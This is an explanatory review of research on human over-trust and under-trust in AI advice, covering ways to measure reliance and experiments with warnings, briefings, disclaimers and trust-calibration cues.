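# Lowering over-trust and raising under-trust in AI: why the two corrections differ

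## Over-trust, under-trust and the cues meant to correct them

A user who over-trusts an artificial intelligence (AI) system expects more of it than it can deliver and tends to accept wrong advice. A user who under-trusts it expects too little and tends to reject correct advice. Both errors occur wherever software makes a recommendation and a person decides, from reading medical scans to pricing used cars. Designers try to correct them by changing what the user sees, using warnings, forced pauses, explanations or a few words of encouragement.

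A common view is that warnings readily reduce reliance on AI, but reduce appropriate reliance along with over-reliance, while encouragement has little effect on people who already distrust the system. This view combines several claims, and separating them requires a few definitions.

### Trust and reliance

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about misplaced trust in automation to the 1980s, when early studies of computerised decision aids found people following advice that was plainly wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley popularised the terms "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) connected both to trust. Its example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after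 its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Its example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, based on beliefs, that a system will help the user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice or handing it the task. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but they have to observe behaviour to see reliance. One occurs without the other more often than one might expect. An operator may trust an automated system but not have time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option available. A cue can therefore change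 what people report about a system without changing their decisions, or change their decisions without changing their beliefs, as a forced pause might.

Over-trust is trust higher than the system's real performance warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust lower than that. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes over-trust slightly differently, as the mistaken belief that the machine will do the task better than the user. Suppose a user who gets 60% of cases right alone believes that a system is right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time. The user over-trusts the system by Lee and See's standard but not by the second one, since the system is more accurate than the user. Unless the user can spot the system's mistakes, they should still follow it, and a cue that lowered their estimate to 80% should not change how much they rely on it.

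### Four outcomes, and why agreement reveals little

To see whether someone relies on advice, a researcher needs to know what that person would have done without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had participants decide, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. In a yes-or-no task, whenever the first decision and the advice conflict, one of them is right and the other wrong, which leaves four possible outcomes:

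- The advice is right and the user accepts it, correcting their own mistake.
- The advice is right and the user rejects it. This is under-reliance.
- The advice is wrong and the user accepts it, giving up a correct answer. This is over-reliance.
- The advice is wrong and the user rejects it.

A user's reliance on AI advice can be summarised by the share of right advice they accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. Schemmer and colleagues call the first "relative AI reliance". In place of the second, they report its complement, "relative self-reliance", which is the share of wrong advice that the user resists.

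They leave out every case in which the first decision and the advice match. If a participant thinks a hotel review is fake, the AI agrees and the participant's answer stays the same, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for the same reason. Including them can be badly misleading. For example, if a user who never looks at the advice and an AI are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of questions. The user will seem to judge the advice very well, accepting 90% of the right advice and only 10% of the wrong, despite never having read it.

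Not every study takes this precaution. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten measured reliance by comparing the final decision with the advice, ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used another method. Rates of "over-reliance" measured in different ways are not comparable.

### Reliance level and discrimination

The two acceptance rates can change for different reasons. A user's reliance level is how often they accept advice overall. Discrimination is how well they tell right advice from wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben each receive 150 pieces of advice that contradict their first answers to yes-or-no questions, and the advice is right in 100 cases. Ann accepts 60% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Ben accepts 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong.

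| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 100) | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 50) | 30 | 10 |
| All advice accepted (out of 150) | 90 (60%) | 90 (60%) |
| Correct final decisions (out of 150) | 80 (53%) | 120 (80%) |

Ann and Ben rely on the AI equally often, so a designer who logged only the number of acceptances could not tell them apart. But Ben makes 50% more correct decisions than Ann. Ann would do better if she accepted everything, which would give her 100 correct decisions.

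If a user accepts a share *r* of right advice and a share *w* of wrong advice, the under-reliance rate is 1 − *r* and the over-reliance rate is *w*, so the two error rates add up to 1 − (*r* − *w*). A cue that shifts *r* and *w* by the same amount lowers one error rate and raises the other equally, which leaves the sum unchanged. To lower the sum, a cue has to increase *r* − *w*.

In practice, most interface changes seem to raise or lower acceptance of right and wrong advice together more than they widen the gap between the two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The simplest version of the interface showed only the AI's verdict. The most detailed version added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications,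 with an explanation for each. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% with the simplest version to 77.4% with the most detailed, and acceptance of wrong advice rose almost as much, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because most of the advice was right; accepting all of it would have scored 75%. The study didn't record what people decided before seeing the advice, so its acceptance rates include an unknown number of cases where they would have agreed with the AI anyway, but the parallel rise is hard to read as better judgement.

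In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations accepted right and wrong advice at similar rates, 29.6% and 28.1%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high resistance to wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but with rates so close together, a general reluctance to switch explains the figures at least as well. When the interface highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, acceptance rose to 38.9% for right advice and only 30.6% for wrong advice. The wider gap is some evidence that people can get better at telling right advice from wrong, though the increase for right advice is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

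Two formal treatments make the same distinction. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, to describe each user by a response bias (a tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality) and a discrimination ability (how well they tell good advice from bad). In that model, a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a bias towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate.

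*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who weighs all the available information correctly. Part of any shortfall, the reliance loss, comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely overall. The rest, the discrimination loss, comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

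Guo and colleagues also use "over-reliance" only for relying on AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, whereas most experiments, and the definitions above, use it for accepting wrong advice. They do this because two findings in the literature seem to conflict. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the people should have relied on it more, yet much of the measured damage comes from people accepting its mistakes. Both can be true at once, as with Ann, who accepts 60% of the wrong advice but would still gain by accepting more of the AI's advice overall.

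### Cues in both directions

A trust calibration cue is a message, signal or interface change meant to bring a user's trust into line with the system's performance. The term comes from work such as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), which describes a method that monitors how a person uses a simulated pothole-inspection drone and shows a cue when their behaviour suggests misplaced trust. Everyday cues are simpler, such as the line under a chatbot's text box reminding users that it makes mistakes, which is meant to reduce over-trust. To correct under-trust, a navigation app might tell a driver who keeps ignoring its detours how many minutes the last one would have saved.

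de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, call the downward correction dampening and the upward one repairing. Trust dampening can work through warnings or through lower expectations set in advance. Upward cues, or encouragement cues, need not be cheerleading: *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that offers users a written argument for the AI's recommendation at moments when their trust is low.

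Cues meant to raise trust in AI may have to overcome algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This reluctance is one reason to suspect that under-trust is harder to correct than over-trust.

### Three claims about the asymmetry

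The idea that the two corrections are unequal can mean any of the following.

1. Cues move reliance down more easily than up.
2. Cues that lower trust also destroy good reliance.
3. The two errors do unequal harm.

Claim 1 concerns how far a cue of a given strength shifts the reliance level in each direction, not which advice the user stops or starts accepting. A warning might lower Ann's reliance from 60% to 40%, while an equally forceful encouragement would raise it only to 64%. Claim 1 would then hold even if the 30 pieces of advice she stopped accepting were all wrong.

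Claim 2 concerns that selection. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning behind it in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. Lower trust makes a person less willing to rely on any advice, so they accept less right advice as well as less wrong advice, although the aim was to prevent only mistaken reliance. They suggest that if trust and distrust are separate dimensions, as some psychologists hold, a person can expect good advice while staying alert for specific reasons to reject it. A cue that increased this alertness could then leave reliance on good advice intact. They acknowledge that evidence for two separate dimensions is scarce.

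Even if claim 2 is true, it does not by itself show that the two corrections differ. Raising reliance has a corresponding drawback, since a user who accepts more advice across the board also accepts more bad advice, as the people pricing used cars did. Claim 2 would support an asymmetry only if warnings reduced good reliance more than encouragement increased bad reliance.

Claim 3 could be true if cues worked equally well in both directions, but we can't test it by counting errors, because a grounded cruise ship and an unused controller in a paper mill would each count as one failure. Guo and colleagues therefore measure both kinds of loss by the payoff a person forgoes. They note that when neither the person nor the AI has real information, every level of reliance does about equally badly. Whether an indiscriminate warning is worth having also depends on the stakes. If a warning cuts Ann's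 acceptance rate from 60% to 40%, she avoids 10 pieces of wrong advice and loses 20 pieces of right advice. She benefits only if accepting a wrong answer harms her more than twice as much as rejecting a right one.

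## Deciding which way a user's reliance needs to move

Before correcting someone's reliance on AI, a designer has to decide whether that person should rely on it more or less. That depends on how often the AI and the person are each right on the same kind of case. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should lean towards the AI if it is right more often than they are, and towards their own judgement if it isn't.

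Suppose a person checking road photographs for potholes is right 80% of the time in any weather, while an automatic inspector is right 90% of the time in sunshine and 50% of the time in storms. If half the photographs were taken in storms, the inspector averages 70%. Going by the averages alone, the person should check every photograph themselves. But using the inspector for the sunny photographs and checking only the stormy ones themselves would raise their accuracy from 80% to 85%.

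The comparison also works when the AI only gives advice. When the person and the inspector disagree about whether a photograph shows a pothole, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are unrelated, the inspector is right in 69% of disagreements in sunshine but only 20% in storms.

### Reading over-trust from choices

Okamura and Yamada built this comparison into their simulated drone, which lets a person choose at each checkpoint between automatic inspection and looking at the photograph themselves. Call the AI's real success rate *a* and the person's own *h*, and call the person's beliefs about these rates *a′* and *h′*. Over-trust then requires two conditions:

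- The person believes that the AI is better at the task (*a′* > *h′*).
- The person is actually better (*h* > *a*).

Under-trust reverses both inequalities. The designer can't observe a person's beliefs, but someone who chooses automatic inspection presumably expects it to do better. The designer can therefore use that choice as a proxy for the first condition and only has to estimate *a* and *h*.

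One odd choice might be a slip or an experiment, so Okamura and Yamada's software waits for a pattern. It flags each choice of automatic inspection made when the person would do better by hand. It shows a cue if it flags the current choice and has also flagged at least one of the two before it. Their first experiment used the rule only for over-trust. Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, added the mirror image for under-trust. Here is how the two-sided rule would treat a person who is right 80% of the time:

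| Checkpoint | AI's success rate | Person's choice | Flag | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | AI | None | No |
| 2 | 90% | AI | None | No |
| 3 | 50% | AI | Over-trust | No |
| 4 | 50% | By hand | None | No |
| 5 | 50% | AI | Over-trust | Yes |
| 6 | 50% | By hand | None | No |
| 7 | 90% | By hand | Under-trust | No |
| 8 | 90% | By hand | Under-trust | Yes |

The rule does not depend on whether any particular inspection succeeded. At checkpoint 5 the AI has an even chance of being right, and the person gets the cue whether or not it is. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's distinction between "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on who could be expected to do better, and "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on who turned out to be right. Counting how much right and wrong advice people accept is outcome-graded, so it can make a sensible choice look like an error when the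 better performer happens to fail.

The researchers set the AI's success rate in the simulator, but they had to measure the human one. People who inspected photographs by hand in the first experiment were right 81% of the time in good weather and 86% in bad. Before a second experiment, Okamura had 32 other people work without the automatic inspector. They were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad, compared with 88% and 50% for the AI. So people were 29 points more accurate than the AI in bad weather, but only five points less accurate in good weather.

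A five-point lead is hard to establish for any one user. If someone gets 80% of 25 practice cases right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and with 100 cases it is still about eight. That precision is enough to show that the person beats an AI that is right half the time, but not that they do worse than one that is right 88% of the time. At least in this set-up, over-trust was easier to diagnose than under-trust. Okamura's software also applied the group's comparison to everyone, so a participant who could get 95% right by hand would have received a cue for under-trust after making good choices.

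Okamura explains that the method applies only when the person and the AI can both do the task, the choice between them recurs, and the person cares mainly about performance. Baggage screening meets these conditions, as does a doctor working with a diagnostic system. A patient consulting an AI doctor doesn't, because the patient can't make the diagnosis themselves.

People also hand work to an AI because they would rather do something else, so Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's success rate by a weighting factor, γ, before comparing it with the AI's. For a driver who wants to answer messages, γ might be 0.6. The driver's 80% then counts as 48%, and choosing an AI that is right half the time no longer counts as over-trust. A γ above 1 suits someone who enjoys doing the task by hand. Okamura later proposed a more general version that assigns a value to each outcome and compares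 expected values, so it can account for how serious each of the two errors is. Neither version settles whose convenience should count, and allowing for the driver's wish to text also excuses texting while an AI that is right half the time steers.

### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, used a different method with a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their testbed keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for the user's trust and one for the chatbot's trustworthiness. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on the user's ratings. The trustworthiness score changes when a hidden observer records a flaw or an improvement in an answer. The software subtracts trustworthiness from trust. If the result is above a set threshold, the software treats it as over-trust and warns the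 user to verify the output. If the result is equally far below zero, the software treats it as under-trust and tells the user that the system generally performs well.

This calculation leaves out the user's actual ability. Someone whose trust score is 0.95 for a chatbot that scores 0.85 would get the warning even if they would do far worse alone.

Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions, one per participant, and logged 144 steps. They found three places where the running system differed from its design.

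The first was the starting point. They had no evidence about the tasks themselves, so they set initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models. Users' initial trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust", although the participants had described themselves as fairly willing to trust the chatbot.

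The thresholds did not work as intended. Ding and colleagues set the lowest one, 0.06, for legal tasks so that the system would intervene most readily there, and the highest, 0.08, for hiring. But the gaps were smaller in the legal sessions. When the researchers applied the thresholds to the logs, the gaps crossed them on 64% of steps in legal sessions, 69% in hiring, and 82% in finance. Overall, the system would have diagnosed a problem on 103 of the 144 steps.

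The third departure concerned what to do about over-trust. The design called for explanations, but those that added background information narrowed the gap in only one of four cases and raised the user's trust further in three. Corrections, in which the chatbot fixed its answer, narrowed the gap in all six cases, but they did so by raising the chatbot's score, because the software counts a correction as evidence of trustworthiness. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose too.

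Timing also caused false diagnoses. In one legal session, the observer recorded a flaw before the participant had seen the answer containing it. The trustworthiness score fell to 0.492 while the trust score stayed at 0.876, so the software registered severe over-trust. Once the participant had read the answer, their trust score fell to 0.650. The standard on-screen messages had little visible effect in either direction. The trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps where only the warning appeared, and on 26 of 38 under-trust steps where only the encouragement appeared. Because the study had 15 participants and an observer chose when to intervene, it provides better evidence about the software than about how people respond to cues.

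### Guessing trust from past interactions

Ding and colleagues asked users to rate the chatbot at every step, which few people would tolerate in ordinary use. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason examined whether software could infer trust from the interaction history instead. Their participants answered questions with an AI's help and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. They counted ratings below 5 as low trust and above 8 as high trust, and tried to predict both in five ways. The simplest used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. Another compared the AI's accuracy so far with the user's, two kept a running score that gave recent outcomes more weight, and the last was a statistical model of how trust changes after each question. They fitted the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others, which contained 900 interactions.

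They judged the results by F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall (*R*), the share of real cases that it catches. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it reaches 1 only if the detector raises no false alarms and misses no real cases. The five methods scored between 0.35 and 0.50 for high trust and between 0.42 and 0.50 for low trust.

Suppose 200 of the 900 interactions involve low trust, and a detector raises 200 alarms, of which 100 are correct. Its F1 is 0.5. Half of its encouragement cues go to people whose trust isn't low, and half of the people with low trust get none. If some of the false alarms involve people whose trust is already high, the encouragement pushes them the wrong way. If a third of interactions involved low trust, a detector could also score 0.5 by raising an alarm every time, which would give no information about which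 interactions those were.

Okamura and Yamada avoid this problem by looking at what people choose, which is easier to record. But a choice shows only which option the person preferred, not how strongly or why.

### When the level is not the main problem

Even when the estimates are good, the evidence may seem to show both over-trust and under-trust. People who have trouble telling good advice from bad reject correct advice and also accept wrong advice, as the people pricing used cars did in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

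To measure this problem separately from a wrong reliance level, Guo and colleagues compare three scores:

- the user's actual score
- the best score possible for someone who accepts the AI's advice exactly as often as the user does
- the score of their ideal decision-maker, who can accept any amount of advice

The gap between the first two is the discrimination loss, and the gap between the last two is the reliance loss. To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's advantage over the better of always following the AI and never following it.

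Ann, as before, accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. Suppose her 150 cases come in two recognisable kinds, 100 familiar and 50 unusual. The AI is right in 90 of the familiar cases but only 10 of the unusual ones. An ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's advice in the familiar cases and reject it in the unusual ones, making 130 correct decisions. The table shows what happens if a cue changes Ann's acceptance rate without helping her tell the two kinds apart.

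| Ann's acceptance rate | Her correct decisions | Best possible at that rate | Discrimination loss | Reliance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 | 98 | 28 | 32 |
| 60% (her current rate) | 80 | 122 | 42 | 8 |
| 67% (the ideal decision-maker's rate) | 83 | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| 80% | 90 | 118 | 28 | 12 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

At Ann's current rate, most of her shortfall comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases. If she accepted advice as often as the ideal decision-maker, she would make only three more correct decisions. If she accepted all of it, she would still be 30 short of the ideal. Her discrimination loss would then be zero, but only because she no longer chooses which advice to accept, and the shortfall would be counted as reliance loss instead. To get more than 100 decisions right, she needs help recognising the unusual cases.

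Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's advice more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination between good and bad advice. A warning would have moved their reliance in the right direction but helped them little. The ideal is a demanding standard because the main calculation assumes hindsight about the experiment's own data, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusions.

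Two other reanalyses show that an interface can reduce one kind of loss without reducing the other. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, telling them the AI's accuracy produced about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the reviews, but a smaller discrimination loss. When people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's brought their reliance closer to the right level, but slightly increased their discrimination loss.

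### Two common misdiagnoses

High trust is easily mistaken for over-trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 publications and left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. Researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate unless they know how capable the system is. They also need to know this to judge a fixed cut-off, such as the 8 out of 10 in Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust*. The simulated AIs in that study were right 71% or 64% of the time, while laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time and doctors, on a different task, 74%, so extreme trust was hard to justify. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that extreme trust may matter less when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

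If an AI is right 98% of the time and its user 75%, for instance, a warning that makes the user redo 20 of every 100 cases by hand will add four or five errors. Raees and Papangelis would not call accepting everything appropriate reliance, because the user would be complying without judging the advice. That fairly describes how well the user tells good advice from bad, but it is no reason to lower their reliance while they have no better way to decide which advice to accept.

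The other misdiagnosis comes from averaging over people who err in opposite directions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. Overall, they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them, and it misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right. The study recommends designing mainly against under-reliance. But one of the strong teams under-relied on the AI and one of the weak teams over-relied on it, so encouraging every team to rely on it more would have helped the first and risked making the second worse.

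Expertise may divide users in a similar way. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was right, the tutors made more errors than the crowd workers under three of the study's four ways of presenting its suggestions. The difference was not significant when the AI gave its reasoning as text alone. Without AI help, the two groups did about equally well on the same questions, which suggests that the tutors were less willing to take the AI's advice rather than worse at the task.

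Splitting users into groups doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the same people may need encouragement to trust AI on one question and a warning against trusting it on the next. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that started with a wrong answer and had one AI agree with it rejected correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams that had started with the right one more than 10% of the time.

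## Lowering over-trust with warnings, pauses and lower expectations

A designer who has decided that someone relies too much on an AI can lower that person's expectations before use, warn them when they make a choice, slow them down, or give them reasons to doubt the advice. de Visser and colleagues list six ways for a robot to dampen a human teammate's trust:

- warn that it may perform badly in the current conditions
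- express low confidence about the task at hand
- add the caveat that it cannot do certain tasks
- explain what it can do, and in which circumstances
- ask for help when it cannot work out what to do
- warn of its limits early enough for teammates to take over some of the work

De Visser and colleagues also suggest showing people what a failure looks like, or how the robot has performed in the past. They proposed these methods as part of a theory and did not test them. They expect dampening to make trust more resilient, because someone who has heard that a robot may fail should lose less trust when it does. But if the robot predicts failures that don't happen, people may trust it less than it deserves.

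Their list includes expectations and warnings but not pauses or counterarguments. A system can give each of these four kinds of cue to every user every time, or only when a user shows signs of over-trust.

| Cue | Constant form | Triggered form | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expectations | A briefing for every new user | A caution before a task the AI does badly | Remember the caution and recognise the cases it covers |
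| Warning | A fixed line under the text box | A message when the user's choices suggest over-trust | Notice it and work out what to do instead |
| Pause | A wait, or a compulsory first answer, every time | A wait only when trust seems too high | Spend the time thinking, and be able to do the task |
| Counterargument | Reasons for and against every recommendation | Reasons against, only when trust seems too high | Know enough to weigh the reasons |

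A fixed warning appears with both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart. At best, it makes the user more careful in general. A triggered warning can do better if it responds to conditions where the AI is less reliable, such as bad weather for an inspection drone. If it responds only to an estimate of the user's trust, it still doesn't indicate whether a particular piece of advice is right.

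### Briefings before use

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a review of research on software agents, puts accurate expectations first among its principles. Its evidence includes a finding that prospective users of a conversational agent for autistic teenagers wanted an explicit briefing on what it could do. This finding doesn't show that briefings change how much people rely on a system.

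Huang and Li (2023) argue in *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration* that forewarning works for people who start with high expectations. They cite an experiment by Pop and colleagues in which such people adjusted well when an automated system improved, but poorly when it got worse. In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people to a conference room, sometimes by a roundabout route, and then an alarm went off. Everyone followed the robot out, including those it had led the long way round. Both results suggest that people may keep over-trusting a system even after seeing it perform badly.

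In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested different briefings for an AI that estimated how likely a skin lesion was to be melanoma, a form of skin cancer. The participants were a representative sample of 418 people in the UK. One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of a lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot.

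All participants then judged predictions for 15 lesions. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the AI most. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between these ratings and six benchmarks, such as the AI's accuracy on the cases each person had seen.

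Whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident made no difference. People who learned about the limitation differed significantly in calibration from those who had seen no examples in three of the six analyses of trust and four of the six analyses of estimated accuracy. Their overall trust in the system, measured with a 30-item questionnaire, did not differ after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as a general tendency to trust AI. Ventura and colleagues had expected exposing limitations to calibrate trust best, and they consider this partly confirmed.

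The briefing may have had only a modest effect because it described a weakness without giving people a way to spot it. Each display showed one image with one set of scores, so people couldn't see whether rotating the image slightly would have changed the scores. This explanation is more likely than inattention, because a check suggested that people had taken in the message.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the briefing added only 3%. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%. Much of the 31% could arise without anyone learning from experience, because the AI did better on some sets of cases than others. A person who rated every prediction at 70 would look well calibrated on one set and badly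 calibrated on another. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the briefing would have changed anyone's decisions.

### Disclaimers that users ignore or admire

Chatbot users are more likely to see a fixed disclaimer than a full briefing. They may stop noticing a warning that they see all the time, an effect called habituation. If 95 of every 100 answers that carry the warning are correct, users learn that they can usually ignore it. They may also take an admission of fallibility as a sign of candour, and trust the system more.

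In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people, most of them highly educated, rated short paragraphs of information in three categories: finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer. Others had one at the end, in ordinary or bold type, or in a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5. Where the disclaimer appeared had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. In open comments, some participants treated the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence.

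The design is too weak to establish either effect. Participants had no decision to make, so the survey couldn't measure reliance. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for people who saw one. A disclaimer can't influence people who never see it, so the scale must have mostly measured something else. There were also only 24 paragraphs for 24 combinations of subject, placement and persuasive wording, so a difference between two conditions could be due to the particular paragraphs used.

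The evidence for habituation comes from the AI paragraphs, which scored 3.11 for influence with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. That difference is too small to support this, and each participant gave only about seven usable ratings in one short survey. Showing that people tune out a warning over time would require following them for longer, which Todkar recommends for future work. Todkar also reports average trust by subject and by persuasive wording, but doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer, so readers can't tell whether disclaimers lower trust at all.

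The candour effect remains plausible, because information can raise people's opinion of a system even when it wasn't meant to. Huang and Li cite a study in which a robot reported unexplained numbers, called "Q-values", while it worked. People with and without a background in AI thought the robot more reliable as a result, apparently because they took numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence.

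Giving a system credit for honesty can be reasonable. A friend who admits to having no sense of direction is more honest than one who hides it, though it would be unwise to follow either through an unfamiliar city. A disclaimer backfires only if the credit for honesty makes people more willing to accept wrong answers. To test this, researchers would have to watch people act on a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the disclaimer.

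### Warnings at the moment of choice

Okamura and Yamada observed participants' choices between automatic and manual inspection in an experiment with a simulated pothole-inspection drone. Participants had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers told them that manual inspection had an average success rate of 75% and that the automatic inspector was very reliable, although weather and sunshine could affect it.

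The weather was good for the first six checkpoints after training, and the inspector's reliability was 90%. Then a thunderstorm reduced visibility, and reliability dropped to 50%. That was worse than reporting "no pothole" every time, which would have been right at 20 of the 30 checkpoints on the route. A meter in the corner of the screen showed everyone the inspector's reliability throughout.

One group had only the meter. The others also got a cue just after they chose automatic inspection, if their recent choices suggested over-trust. It took one of four forms:

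- a red warning triangle
- a tone that fell in pitch, to suggest low confidence
- a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated drone with cartoon eyes

The table compares the first six checkpoints, in good weather, with the 10th to 15th, in bad weather.

| Cue | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, bad weather | Sensitivity (*d′*), bad weather | Accuracy, bad weather |
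|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter only | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Words | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon face | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Manual inspection rose significantly in all four groups with cues, while the rise with the meter alone was small enough to be chance. During the storm, people who saw the words inspected by hand significantly more often than people with only the meter or the cartoon face. No other difference between groups was significant, so the triangle, tone and face weren't clearly more effective than the meter alone, and the words weren't clearly more effective than the triangle or tone.

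Sensitivity, or *d′*, measures how well the final reports distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, and a score of zero means they were no better than guessing. It reflects the combined performance of the person and the drone, not the person's ability to tell good advice from bad. During the storm, sensitivity was significantly higher with the words than with the meter alone. Accuracy was also 12 percentage points higher, but a test across all five groups found no significant difference in accuracy.

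The accuracy figures are close to what the shift in reliance alone would produce. In bad weather, people inspecting by hand were right 86% of the time and the drone was right 50%. A group that inspected 63% of checkpoints by hand should therefore be right on about 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73% of them, and a group that inspected 22% by hand should be right on 58%. The actual figures were 72% and 60%. The words probably improved accuracy by getting people to inspect more checkpoints by hand, but the groups were too small to confirm it.

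The set-up also favoured any cue that lowered reliance. Automatic inspection was a worse choice than manual inspection at every checkpoint during the storm, so a warning could hardly discourage anyone from relying on the drone when they should have. In ordinary use, good and bad advice are mixed, so a warning can also lead people to reject good advice.

Missing participants and uneven group sizes also complicate the result. Of the 194 people who took part, 78 are missing from the figures because they steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time. That left groups of 18 to 29 people. If each group began with about 39 people, the triangle group lost more than half its members and the words group lost about a quarter, so the groups may have differed in more than the cue they saw.

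The time limit also gave people a reason to use the drone. Okamura and Yamada expected people to take about 10 seconds to reach each checkpoint, then 10 seconds to inspect it automatically or 15 to inspect it by hand. At that pace, inspecting all 22 checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, 40 more than the limit. Some choices that the software treated as over-trust may therefore have been attempts to finish on time. That makes the response to the words more impressive, since people accepted slower work after seeing them.

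### Why the words worked best

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the words helped because they referred to the user's choice. The other cues signalled that something was wrong but left people to work out what to do. The tone was also harder to hear over the drone and the thunder. They tentatively advise making a cue noticeable and connecting it to the user's next action.

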